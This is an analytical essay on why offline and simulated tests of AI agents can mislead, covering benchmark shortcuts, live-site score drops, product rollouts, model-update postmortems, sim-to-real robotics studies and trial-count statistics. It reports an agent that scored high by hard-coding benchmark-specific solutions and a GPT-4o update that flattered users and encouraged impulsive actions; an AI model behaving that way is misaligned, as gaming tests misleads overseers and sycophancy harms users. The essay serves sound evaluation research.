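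Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company also temporarily stopped many evaluations with internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need that access. Tighter isolation protects outsiders, but it can make a test easier to recognise if websites don't load or tools return artificial replies. AISI plans to restrict network access more precisely while keeping its tests realistic. It will also monitor the tests as they run, since an agent may still find a connection that the testers overlooked.

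## Documented cases in which offline results misled

People outside a test may notice when it reaches a live system. A misleading pass is harder to document, because somebody has to compare the result with what happened afterwards. Published cases differ in how far they take this comparison, and the table sets out three grades of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | What happened | Example with the heater agent |
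|---|---|---|
| Lower score | The agent does worse on a better test | It passes 90% of tests in simple homes but 60% in more varied ones |
| Failure in use | Something that passed offline doesn't work in its intended setting | It passes in the simulator, but a real heater stays on |
| Reversed release | A company ships because of the result, then withdraws the product or regrets the decision | The company updates every customer's agent after a clean test, then restores the old version |

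A failure in use can be a false clearance if the agent failed on the same property it had passed in testing. A lower score is not one, because nobody has deployed the agent. A reversed release also shows that the test result affected a decision. Outsiders can seldom establish this, because they would need to know what the test found, that the company relied on it, and why the company changed its mind.

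### A leaderboard score that relied on shortcuts

In 2024, an agent called STeP led the rankings on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. It completed 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next agent. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found that STeP's developers had hard-coded ways of solving the benchmark's particular tasks.

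Several tasks on the copy of Reddit involve opening a user's profile. The agent STeP did this by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address, which works only until the site changes its URL format. The risk of failure grows when an agent relies on many such rules in one task.

STeP's developers wanted reusable policies for tasks they knew in advance, and *AI Agents That Matter* accepts that the design made sense for that purpose. It objects that a developer could take the 35.8% score as the success rate to expect on other websites. The paper predicts that STeP would do drastically worse there, which seems likely, but it includes no tests of the agent on new sites. The prediction is well argued, but the paper doesn't document a failure in use or a company that chose STeP because of its rank.

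The paper's wider survey suggests that other benchmarks had the same weakness. Only five of 17 benchmarks had or planned to add a suitable held-out set, meaning test material that developers cannot see while building an agent. Of the eight meant to cover a whole domain, such as web browsing, only one did.

*AI Agents That Matter* found that NovelQA, a benchmark that tests language models with questions about novels, can mislead developers about cost. A developer can put the whole novel into the prompt or use a program that retrieves only the relevant passages. The two methods were about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much in NovelQA's format, where all the questions about a novel are asked at once and the model processes the book only once. When questions arrive one at a time, as they would from a real reader, the model has to process the whole book again for each question, and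 retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much. A developer who relied on the benchmark's format would therefore greatly underestimate how much retrieval saves.

Some of the faults the paper describes lower the agent's score. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post, so posting tasks run one after another are more likely to fail. Most benchmarks also leave out the people who would correct an agent in practice. The paper cites a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

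*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses a later, improved release of WebArena with audited tasks and answers, repeatable grading and version-controlled data. This release keeps the original setting, so rules written for its six websites could still earn points.

### From nearly 90% to 61%

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, measured a fall in scores. They tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled any disagreement.

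OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%, with Browser Use at 30.0%. Developers had earlier reported success rates close to 90% for Operator and Browser Use on another benchmark, WebVoyager. All six agents date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

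WebVoyager also sends agents to live websites, so both scores come from online evaluation, and the gap between them does not measure the difference between offline tests and deployment. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, rules and graders, each of which could explain part of the gap.

WebVoyager's tasks are easier than Online-Mind2Web's. Xue and colleagues wrote a very simple agent that searches Google, opens one result and looks for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web. For the main test, they told the agents not to use Google Search, so that the scores would measure how well the agents navigate websites. Most real users wouldn't mind if an agent used Google, so the new scores may somewhat underestimate everyday usefulness.

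On tasks that took a person five steps or fewer, Operator succeeded 83.1% of the time and Claude 90.4%. The overall scores imply that Operator succeeded on about 53% of the longer tasks and Claude on about 43%. A score near 90% was therefore close to Operator's success rate on easy tasks, but it was a mistake to read it as a success rate for the web in general.

WebVoyager's automatic grader also passed too many runs. With GPT-4o as the judging model, it agreed with people on 73.9% of runs on average, and it often accepted claims the agent had invented in its final answer. Xue and colleagues built a replacement, WebJudge, which lists what the task requires, selects the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded.

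Their figures allow a reader to work out how many of WebJudge's passes were wrong. Let A be its rate of agreement with people, J the share of runs it passes and H the share that people pass. If w is the share it wrongly passes and m the share it wrongly fails, then

w + m = 1 − A and w − m = J − H,

so

w = (1 − A + J − H) / 2.

For Operator's runs, WebJudge with OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with human judges 83.7% of the time. It passed 58.3% of the runs, while the humans passed 61.3%. These figures imply that the share of all runs it wrongly passed, w, was about 6.7%, so about 11% of its passes were wrong. With GPT-4o as the judging model, about 20% were wrong. The success rate from o4-mini was only three points below the human one because its wrong passes offset most of its wrong failures.

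The original Mind2Web (2023) scores agents on saved portions of websites. Xue and colleagues checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. An agent could match an outdated solution perfectly and still fail on the current site, though they did not measure how often this happens. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) warns that results from live benchmarks can also become less reliable without regular curation.

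Online-Mind2Web is closer to real use than a test on a stored website, but it involved no customers. Agents scored lower on it. They would also score lower on SWE-bench if maintainers judged their patches, since METR found that maintainers would reject many that pass the benchmark's tests.

### Faster alone, slower in the model

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, such as the calculations for one layer of a neural network. AI agents can write and tune kernels, and testers usually time each kernel on its own. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that an agent had optimised for a layer in an image-recognition model. The kernel was substantially faster than the original when timed alone, but the full model ran more slowly with it.

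The reason was where the data sat in memory. The isolated test created new random inputs, which the processor had to fetch from main memory. In the full model, the previous layer had just produced the inputs, so they were still in the cache, which is smaller and much faster than main memory.

In an invented example, the original kernel takes 10 microseconds to calculate and 10 to fetch its inputs, while the new one takes 13 and 2. The new kernel is faster in isolation, at 15 microseconds compared with 20. Inside the model, the inputs have already arrived, so fetching takes almost no time and the new kernel is slower, at about 13 microseconds compared with 10. A change that speeds up fetching can therefore give no benefit inside the model, or even slow it down.

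The isolated test gave every run a clean start, which made the timings easy to compare but removed a condition that was always present in use. Saved-state tests involve the same kind of choice.

Zeng and colleagues describe two other ways that passing an isolated test can mislead. A kernel may read past the end of its data without crashing in the test, because the neighbouring memory happens to be accessible, but the same mistake can crash the program when the kernel runs in the full model. A kernel may also speed up how a language model processes the whole prompt but not how it then writes its output, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

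Even a real improvement can look larger in isolation. On one type of processor, a kernel for Google's RecurrentGemma models ran 6.85 times as fast as the original on its own task. The complete models, with all accepted changes, ran 1.83 and 1.24 times as fast, depending on their size. If a component takes a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

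1 / (1 − f + f/s).

A component that takes half the time can therefore never make the program more than twice as fast, however good its own result looks.

The slower image model is a failure in use, but it is weak evidence. The researchers chose this single example to motivate their own system, which accepts a kernel only after testing it in the full model. They measured the slowdown in a test workload, and no customers depended on it. The case also concerns code that an agent wrote rather than how an agent uses tools. Zhan and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real lamps is closer to smart-home agents, though scripts issued most of its commands.

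### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home use language models to control devices in customers' homes. The assistants they replace mostly matched recognised phrases to fixed actions. The Verge's *Google says its confusing Gemini Home rollout is going just great* notes that the newer design handles context better but leaves more room for error. Anish Kattukaran, Google Home's chief product officer, told the outlet that language models are not so good at producing the same predictable output repeatedly. That is a serious weakness for households that give the same commands every day, such as turning on a light.

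Google began releasing Gemini for Home through an early access programme in October 2025. In a post to customers, Kattukaran said the company wanted them to try the features and give feedback while it worked to perfect the product. In February 2026, Android Authority (2026) reported that hundreds of users were still complaining on Reddit about commands that failed and routines that wouldn't run, although its writer had also seen improvements. The next month, Android Authority's *Google swears that fixes are on the way for these Home glitches* (2026) described an assistant that gave confused answers about its own capabilities, a problem Google said it was preparing to fix.

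Complaints continued after that. ChannelNews' *Google's Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* reports trouble with alarms, automations and device control, including tasks that some users say worked reliably with the older Google Assistant. It adds that in June Kattukaran again described the work as in progress.

Similarly, users found Alexa+ less dependable than the old Alexa for simple routines and everyday commands, according to Apfelpage's *Prime-Kunden werden mit Alexa+ "zwangsbeglückt"*. Amazon confirmed that they could switch back with a spoken command. In November 2026, a reviewer switched back after a week, as he recounts in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026). He had used Alexa for years to switch lights, set timers and play the radio, and felt that Amazon had spoiled what used to work.

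Other people have had good experiences. A Consumer Reports reviewer told Alexa+ that the bathroom was damp, and it turned on the extractor fan. It also set up a routine from a spoken description, which used to require going through many menus. TechRadar's *Should you upgrade to Gemini for Home?* found that some users reported several bugs with Google's assistant and others reported none. Forum complaints can show that a fault exists but not how common it is, because people whose lights work have little reason to post.

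None of these statements and reports includes a pre-launch test result, so the failures cannot be traced to a misleading test. Amazon and Google may have run tests that wrongly passed the assistants, or they may have found the faults and released the products anyway, or never tested the commands that later failed. Showing that a test was misleading would require a command's offline pass rate and its failure rate in homes.

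Google's description of early access suggests that it knew the product was unfinished. In an article carried by Digitpatrox, a writer who spoke to two professors concluded that the easiest way forward for companies seems to be to release such assistants and improve them in use. If that is what happened, customers were taking part in an online evaluation, and offline results may not have misled anyone. The two rollouts are evidence of trouble in use, but without offline results to compare them with, they don't belong in any of the three grades.

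### An update that users liked at first

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is much better documented, because OpenAI described both its tests and its decision to release the update. The case involves a chat model in ChatGPT rather than an agent operating tools. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks the company makes before a release. Offline tests cover skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and separate evaluations test for safety problems. Experienced staff talk to the model to see whether its behaviour seems right. The company then gives the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their reactions with those of people using the old version.

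The offline results for OpenAI's update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose not to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and launched it.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night to reduce it. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, April 28. OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call".

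It is less clear how much the offline tests were to blame. Their results supported the launch, but OpenAI attributes its decision to positive signals from users who had tried the model, and those signals came from the A/B test, a form of online evaluation.

The launch process had no test that tracked sycophancy, so no test had wrongly cleared the model of it. Good results on other properties had supported the much broader conclusion that the update was fit to ship. A smart-home company would make the same mistake if it tested whether an agent could operate every device and then released it without checking whether it would unlock the door for a stranger.

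The A/B test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to measure success, but the update had also been trained with a new reward based on such ratings. A model that learns to please people in the moment can do well on both, so agreement between the training signal and the test added little reassurance. The same is true when two simulators agree because both treat a lamp as switching off immediately.

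OpenAI also reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have caused the problem. This is still an early assessment and is not based on a controlled experiment.

### Bugs that ordinary evaluations missed

Anthropic's models started giving some users worse answers, though the company had not intended any change in quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025.

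One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The other two bugs disrupted how the models chose their next words. One of them sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

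Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that grades only the finished work can therefore pass a run that included mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A rough calculation shows how easily noise can hide a rare fault. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of its tests, and a bug lowers this to 60% on 0.8% of requests. The average pass rate falls by

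0.008 × (80 − 60) = 0.16 percentage points.

With 1,000 test runs, the standard error is about 1.3 points, eight times the drop. A tester would need roughly 250,000 runs for the drop to be twice the standard error. Searching for the affected requests would take much less work. Anthropic has since added checks for unexpected characters in the output.

More runs would not help if the test never reached the faulty part of the system. An evaluation on a correctly configured server cannot reveal that the live service is sending requests elsewhere. Anthropic therefore planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

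One of the bugs behaved differently depending on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Evaluations missed these failures, which appeared in use, but the postmortem doesn't cite a particular test pass as the reason for shipping any of the changes. It therefore doesn't document a release that was based on an offline result and later reversed.

### A coding agent's instructions

In another case, from 2026, Anthropic linked its decision about Claude Code to a test result. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains three separate changes that made the agent worse. Users described very different symptoms because each change affected different people at different times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

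| Change | What Anthropic knew before release | What happened next | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4: less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits | Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 | Reversed release, but the test had given fair warning |
| March 26: deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | The code passed reviews, automated tests and internal use | A bug kept deleting reasoning on every later turn until Anthropic fixed it on April 10 | Failure in use |
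| April 16: an instruction to write less | Weeks of testing showed no decline | A broader set of tests found a decline, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20 | Reversed release that relied on a misleading result |

A reversal alone is not evidence of a bad test. With the March 4 change, for example, Anthropic knew that the agent would become slightly less capable but misjudged how much its users would care.

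The March 26 bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From then on, the agent kept losing its record of why it had taken earlier steps, and became forgetful and repetitive. A test that starts every run from a new session would not trigger the bug. A tester could reproduce it by making a saved session appear more than an hour old, but would first have to think of idle time as part of the environment state. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce.

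The April 16 instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Anthropic says it was confident enough to ship the instruction after several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations that showed no regressions. During its investigation, the company removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

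This is strong evidence that an offline result influenced a release, but weaker evidence of harm. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, weeks before it added the instruction, and it doesn't report how many of them concerned this change. The 3% figure comes from another offline evaluation, and Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it tried or how uncertain the figure is. If it tried twenty, one might show a small drop by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. The narrower tests misled the company, which corrected the mistake within days after running a wider set of tests of the same general kind.

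### Why reversed releases are hard to find

The GPT-4o update and the Claude Code instruction are the two cases here in which good test results encouraged a company to ship something it later withdrew. Only the Claude Code case concerns a tool-using agent. The descriptions of both cases rely on the companies' own accounts, and outsiders cannot check the original test results or what people said when deciding to ship.

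Most companies publish much less than this. They may announce a benchmark score or apologise for a fault, but they rarely say which test led to the release. So even when a failure is well known, readers can find complaints but not the company's reasons for shipping, as with the Alexa+ and Gemini for Home rollouts.

The published cases are also a biased sample. A company has a reason to explain an update that annoyed many customers, but little reason to write about one that worked as its tests predicted. A fault that affects only a few homes may never get enough attention to be investigated.

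Counting known failures cannot give a False Clearance Risk, because the calculation also requires the total number of updates that passed testing. Suppose a company publicly explains two bad releases in a year, both of which had passed its tests. If it shipped 10 updates after clean tests that year, at least 20% of those passes were misleading. If it shipped 400, the known failures amount to 0.5%.

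OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 avoid this problem because Williams and colleagues registered predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour and then reported how all of them turned out, including the bad misses. To handle release decisions the same way, a company would have to record each test result and its reason for shipping before release, then publish the outcome whether or not anything went wrong.

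## Deciding whether to deploy after a simulated pass

A simulator may correctly predict which of two agents will do better without predicting how often either will fail, so a company that records its reason for a release has to know which prediction it is relying on. If a new heater agent passes 90% of simulated mornings and the old one passes 80%, the new one is probably better. But the company can't infer from those figures whether a real heater will stay on by mistake once a month or once a year.

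*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, describes a simulated test of eight versions of a two-armed robot's control software. The team adapted a video-generating model to simulate what the robot's cameras would see. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. A developer could have used it to pick the best version, but might have blocked versions that were good enough if they had to reach a fixed success rate in the simulator.

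### Measuring whether a ranking holds

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)],

where N is the number of agents and dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks. It equals 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The invented example below compares three heater agents in two simulators.

| Agent | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
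|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| B | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 65% |

Simulator X swaps A and B in its ranking, and Simulator Y swaps B and C. Both have a rank correlation of 0.5, but choosing B over A lowers real success by two percentage points, while choosing C over B lowers it by 38.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to take account of this. For each pair of agents in the wrong order, the violation is the gap between their real success rates. MMRV takes each agent's largest violation and averages over the agents:

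MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ,

where Vᵢⱼ = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, and 0 otherwise. R is the real success rate. Simulator X scores (0.02 + 0.02 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.013, and Simulator Y scores (0 + 0.38 + 0.38) / 3 ≈ 0.253. Lower is better.

Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates are accurate. A simulator that gave the three agents 9%, 8% and 5% would have a perfect rank correlation and an MMRV of zero. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it would also be perfect, at 1, if every simulated score were exactly 20 points too high.

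### What robot tests found

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room into the Habitat simulator and tested nine navigation models in both. Each model had to drive a small robot to a given point among cardboard obstacles. With settings close to those of a 2019 competition, nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18.

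One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, and the models had learned to take shortcuts this way. The real robot stopped when it touched something. With sliding turned off, the correlation for success rose to 0.844. For a measure that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

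These improved figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine models and the same room. The correlation might be lower elsewhere. Adding random errors to the simulated robot's movements didn't help, perhaps because those errors were unlike the real robot's.

*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned off sliding along walls because of this result, and *Out of the Box* (2021) reports that robots trained with sliding tend to get stuck when they try it in a real building. Similarly, a smart-home model trained in a simulator that returns a helpful error for every bad command might learn to send commands carelessly and wait for corrections.

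Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for robot arms, to rank control models rather than to reproduce a real room exactly. Its ranking accuracy depended on the settings. Across six models, the ranking error (MMRV) averaged 0.056 when the scenes used photographs of the real background and matching colours and textures, and 0.143 when the researchers instead averaged results over many randomly altered scenes. On one task, less accurate settings for the arm's stiffness and damping raised the error from 0.031 to as much as 0.100.

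Partial realism could make the simulation rank models less accurately. In a smaller comparison of three models opening and closing drawers, using a real background and a matching drawer but an unmatched robot arm raised MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142. Matching the arm as well lowered it to 0.050. The researchers suspect that the inconsistent appearance confused the models.

They also ranked the six models without a simulator, by measuring how far each model's proposed movements were from recorded demonstrations. This gave an MMRV of 0.375, far worse than either version of SIMPLER. The method has the same weakness as scoring a phone agent's taps against a recording.

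A simulator that worked for one set of models may not work for the next. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer robot models in three simulators and on a real robot. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER and 0.70 for REALM, the best simulator. The tasks and the robot also differed from those of 2024, so the newer models may not be the only reason for SIMPLER's low correlation.

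The third simulator, VLA-Arena, reproduced the real ranking exactly when the researchers reworded the robots' instructions, but its rank correlation was zero when they changed the lighting or image quality. The samples are small, with five real runs for each combination of model, task and type of change. With five models, a random order would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

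*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a much higher rank correlation of 0.970 between eight models' simulated results and a leaderboard of real-robot tests. Agreement improved as the researchers ran more trials across more varied tasks and surroundings.

### Screening customer-service agents at Nubank

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, an online bank, uses simulation to decide which changes to its customer-service agents to test live. The team first states what a change should improve and what result would count as success. It then runs the current agent and the changed one against simulated customers with the same settings. A change that meets the standard goes into an A/B test with real customers, and the others go back for revision.

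A language model simulates the tools that change something, such as one that reissues a card. It supplies replies that fit the simulated customer's situation and the earlier replies in the conversation. Alcobaça and colleagues accept that this does not test the bank's own systems, their delays or any lasting side effects.

To see how far they could trust the simulator, they compared its results with live ones for four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. A language model checked each conversation for five kinds of failure. The table gives each version's average failure scores in 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations. Lower scores are better. The last column comes from a simpler simulator, in which one model plays the customer and another plays the tools.

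| Version | Real customers | Nubank's simulator | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.331 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.338 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.457 |

Nubank's simulator correctly ranked version 4 first and version 2 last, but swapped versions 1 and 3. Its MMRV is about 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the simpler simulator, which ranked the best version last. Both simulators used capable models, so a tester can't assume that a good model with a sensible prompt will rank agents correctly.

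The scores themselves were less reliable. Nubank's simulator made version 2 look 12 points worse than it was and version 1 almost 8 points better. If Nubank had required a failure score below 0.35 to ship, versions 1, 3 and 4 would have passed in simulation, but only version 4 met that standard with real customers. The same model judged both the simulated and the real conversations, so agreement between the two sets of scores doesn't show that its verdicts were right.

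The simulated customers typed a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. About a quarter of real conversations contained only one customer message. An agent that handles detailed explanations well may do worse when a customer sends only a short message such as "card?".

Nubank then used the process to develop a broader agent for managing cards. The starting version transferred customers to human staff unnecessarily in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three revisions did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and a fourth lowered the rate to 16.0%. In a live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the older delivery agent. The new agent's customer-satisfaction score, the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, was 36.69 points higher.

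This is good evidence that the process produced a better agent. It doesn't test the predicted drop from 22.4% to 16.0%, because the live comparison was with a different, older agent. Customers also didn't try the three rejected revisions, so nobody knows whether any of them were wrongly blocked.

The bank's search through a range of open models shows why a single bad score in simulation shouldn't decide whether to deploy a model. The team screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It left fewer conversations incomplete than the current model, GPT-5.2, but failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The team revised the prompt to reduce those failures and then ran a live test. The share of sessions completed without a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction showed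 no statistically significant change.

### How many live trials a claim needs

A good ranking can decide which agent to test next. A claim about how often the agent fails in use needs trials in use. Suppose the heater agent fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

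n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | One month |
| 1% | 299 | Ten months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | More than eight years |

A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs 473 trials to support the 1% claim, and should choose that plan before testing starts. Adding trials after each failure until the result looks acceptable would make the stated confidence too high. By this standard, even the 240 lamp trials in the main SimVerity home, all of which settled correctly, are too few to show a failure rate below 1%.

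The company also has to consider how many homes it serves. At a failure rate of 0.1% per home per day, 10,000 homes would have about ten failures every day.

Estimating the rate of even a common problem can take many cases. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol directed two human workers in Cairo who were buying parts and assembling desk lamps. Technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, giving a 90% interval of 27% to 85% for the true rate. Estimating the rate to within ten points would take about 65 cases, or 13 projects of the same size.

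### Why repeats in one home are not separate homes

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions the agent will meet, which isn't true of repeated mornings in one home. Suppose the agent fails every day in the 5% of homes where thick walls block the plug's signal, and never fails elsewhere. A tester who picks one home at random has a 95% chance of seeing 299 passes in a row. Those passes are strong evidence about that home, but they are a sample of only one for estimating the share of homes where the signal is blocked. By the same formula, one good home can rule out only a share above 95%.

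Most cases lie between fully independent trials and trials that all share one fate. With m trials in each home and a correlation c between trials in the same home, n trials are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)c]

independent ones. If 30 homes run ten trials each and c is 0.3, the 300 trials are worth about 81. With no failures, that supports a failure rate below roughly 3.6%, not 1%.

The robot study has the same limitation. Kadian and colleagues did 405 real runs over 40.5 hours, but all in one room. Likewise, more trials in SimVerity's main home would not have shown that its completion failures did not occur at the other two sites.

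Verdicts from the same conversation can also be correlated. Each Nubank conversation received five verdicts, so Alcobaça and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole conversations. Treating the five verdicts as independent could have made those margins misleading.

To support a claim about homes in general, a company needs to test the agent in many homes chosen to resemble those of its customers. Volunteers who enjoy gadgets probably have better wireless networks than most people. The company also needs to test for enough days in each home to find problems that build up, such as forgotten rules.

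### What only a sandbox can do

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. If a guest without a phone is asleep upstairs on one day in a thousand, a tester would need 2,995 home-days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such day. A simulator can produce 3,000 such days in an afternoon, each with a different guest, room and set of rules. The results show how the agent treats guests, but they don't measure how often guests stay.

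Google DeepMind's team used its video simulator to look for unsafe robot behaviour in generated scenes with hazards such as a sharp knife or a person near the robot. The team then reproduced some of that behaviour on a real robot. Starting with real trials would have put the robot and the people around it at risk.

The fixed conditions that make comparisons fair also help engineers fix an agent. They can replay the exact morning when the heater agent failed and check whether a change works.

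Simulators are also useful because they are fast. The navigation tests that took 40.5 hours with a robot took less than a minute in Habitat, and Nubank usually ran 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. A simulator can catch serious faults that are really in the agent without affecting customers, even when a pass is weak evidence that the agent is ready to deploy.

### When benchmarks understate an agent

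Sandbox and benchmark results can also understate what an agent can do. A capable agent may fail because it hits a CAPTCHA, a limit on requests or a button that doesn't work reliably. Testers who run hundreds of tasks can't remove every obstacle by hand or spend hundreds of dollars on each attempt.

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as a complement. An open-world evaluation consists of a few long, difficult tasks, usually in real settings. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and they study the logs closely afterward. The first experiment in their series, called CRUX, had an agent publish an app. It cost roughly $1,000 in total, of which about $25 was model use for writing the app. Nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The one avoidable intervention was needed because the agent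 lost track of where it kept some login details.

A coding benchmark would have covered only part of that work, because the agent also had to publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and pass the review. Its success is an early warning that agents may soon be able to submit apps in large numbers. The researchers told Apple about it four weeks before publishing.

One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability because it is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that such tests are hard to reproduce and can't cleanly rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Websites change between tests, reviewers can miss things in very long logs, and human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did on its own.

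An open-world test of a smart-home agent might have it run a real flat for two weeks. A tester who wants to find out what the agent can do may reasonably restart the router so that the agent can carry on. But for a release decision, the tester should count the restart as a failure unless customers could be expected to restart the router themselves.

Records from a real attempt can also help build a better sandbox. Ahmed and Khalil built their repeatable simulation from the records of the Cairo project. An early version was too easy, and an agent reached its target with an untested lamp design that worked every time. They then made shops run out of stock and workers make mistakes at rates based on their counts. Those rates are still rough because the records come from one project with two workers.

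### A staged decision for the heater

A sensible company would test the heater agent in stages, moving from cheap, safe tests to expensive, realistic ones. Passing a stage would justify only moving to the next one. The figures in this plan are illustrative, and the company should set its own before testing starts, based on how much harm a failure could do.

| Stage | What the company runs | What allows the next step | What stops it |
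|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of varied homes over several simulated days, with guests, flat phone batteries, old rules and lost commands | The agent beats the current version by a margin set in advance and handles every listed hazard | It switches the heater off despite clear signs that somebody is home, or claims success after a command has failed |
| Real software, virtual devices | The actual home-control software with a virtual plug and phones | Rules survive a restart, and the agent copes with late and missing updates | It acts on an old state, repeats commands harmfully or leaves conflicting rules |
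| Supervised physical trials | Real plugs in several homes, with a harmless load in place of the heater and a meter measuring the current | No failures in at least 299 trials, and few trials without a usable reading | The software shows "off" while current is flowing, and the agent doesn't notice |
| Limited release | A small, varied group of customers, with a separate safety cut-off and a quick way to restore the old version | Enough homes and weeks without failures to support the planned claim | One dangerous failure, or more minor ones than the plan allows |

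Simulation is mainly useful for rejecting bad candidates and choosing between good ones. If a company has never compared its simulator with real homes, it shouldn't shorten the physical trials because of a 99% pass rate in simulation. The simulated tests should also include a do-nothing agent for comparison.

The second stage can find faults in how the agent and the control software work together, but it can't detect a plug with a stuck relay, however many runs the company adds. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule for this problem, under which a claim about deployment is no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. Under this rule, ten thousand successful simulations would not make up for never measuring the current.

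In the physical trials, the meter must not rely on the plug's own report. A lamp or another harmless load lets the company test missed commands without a fire risk, but a heater draws much more current, so the company also needs evidence that the plug is rated for it. The 299 trials should cover as many homes as the company can manage, because trials in only five homes can't support a 1% claim about customers in general.

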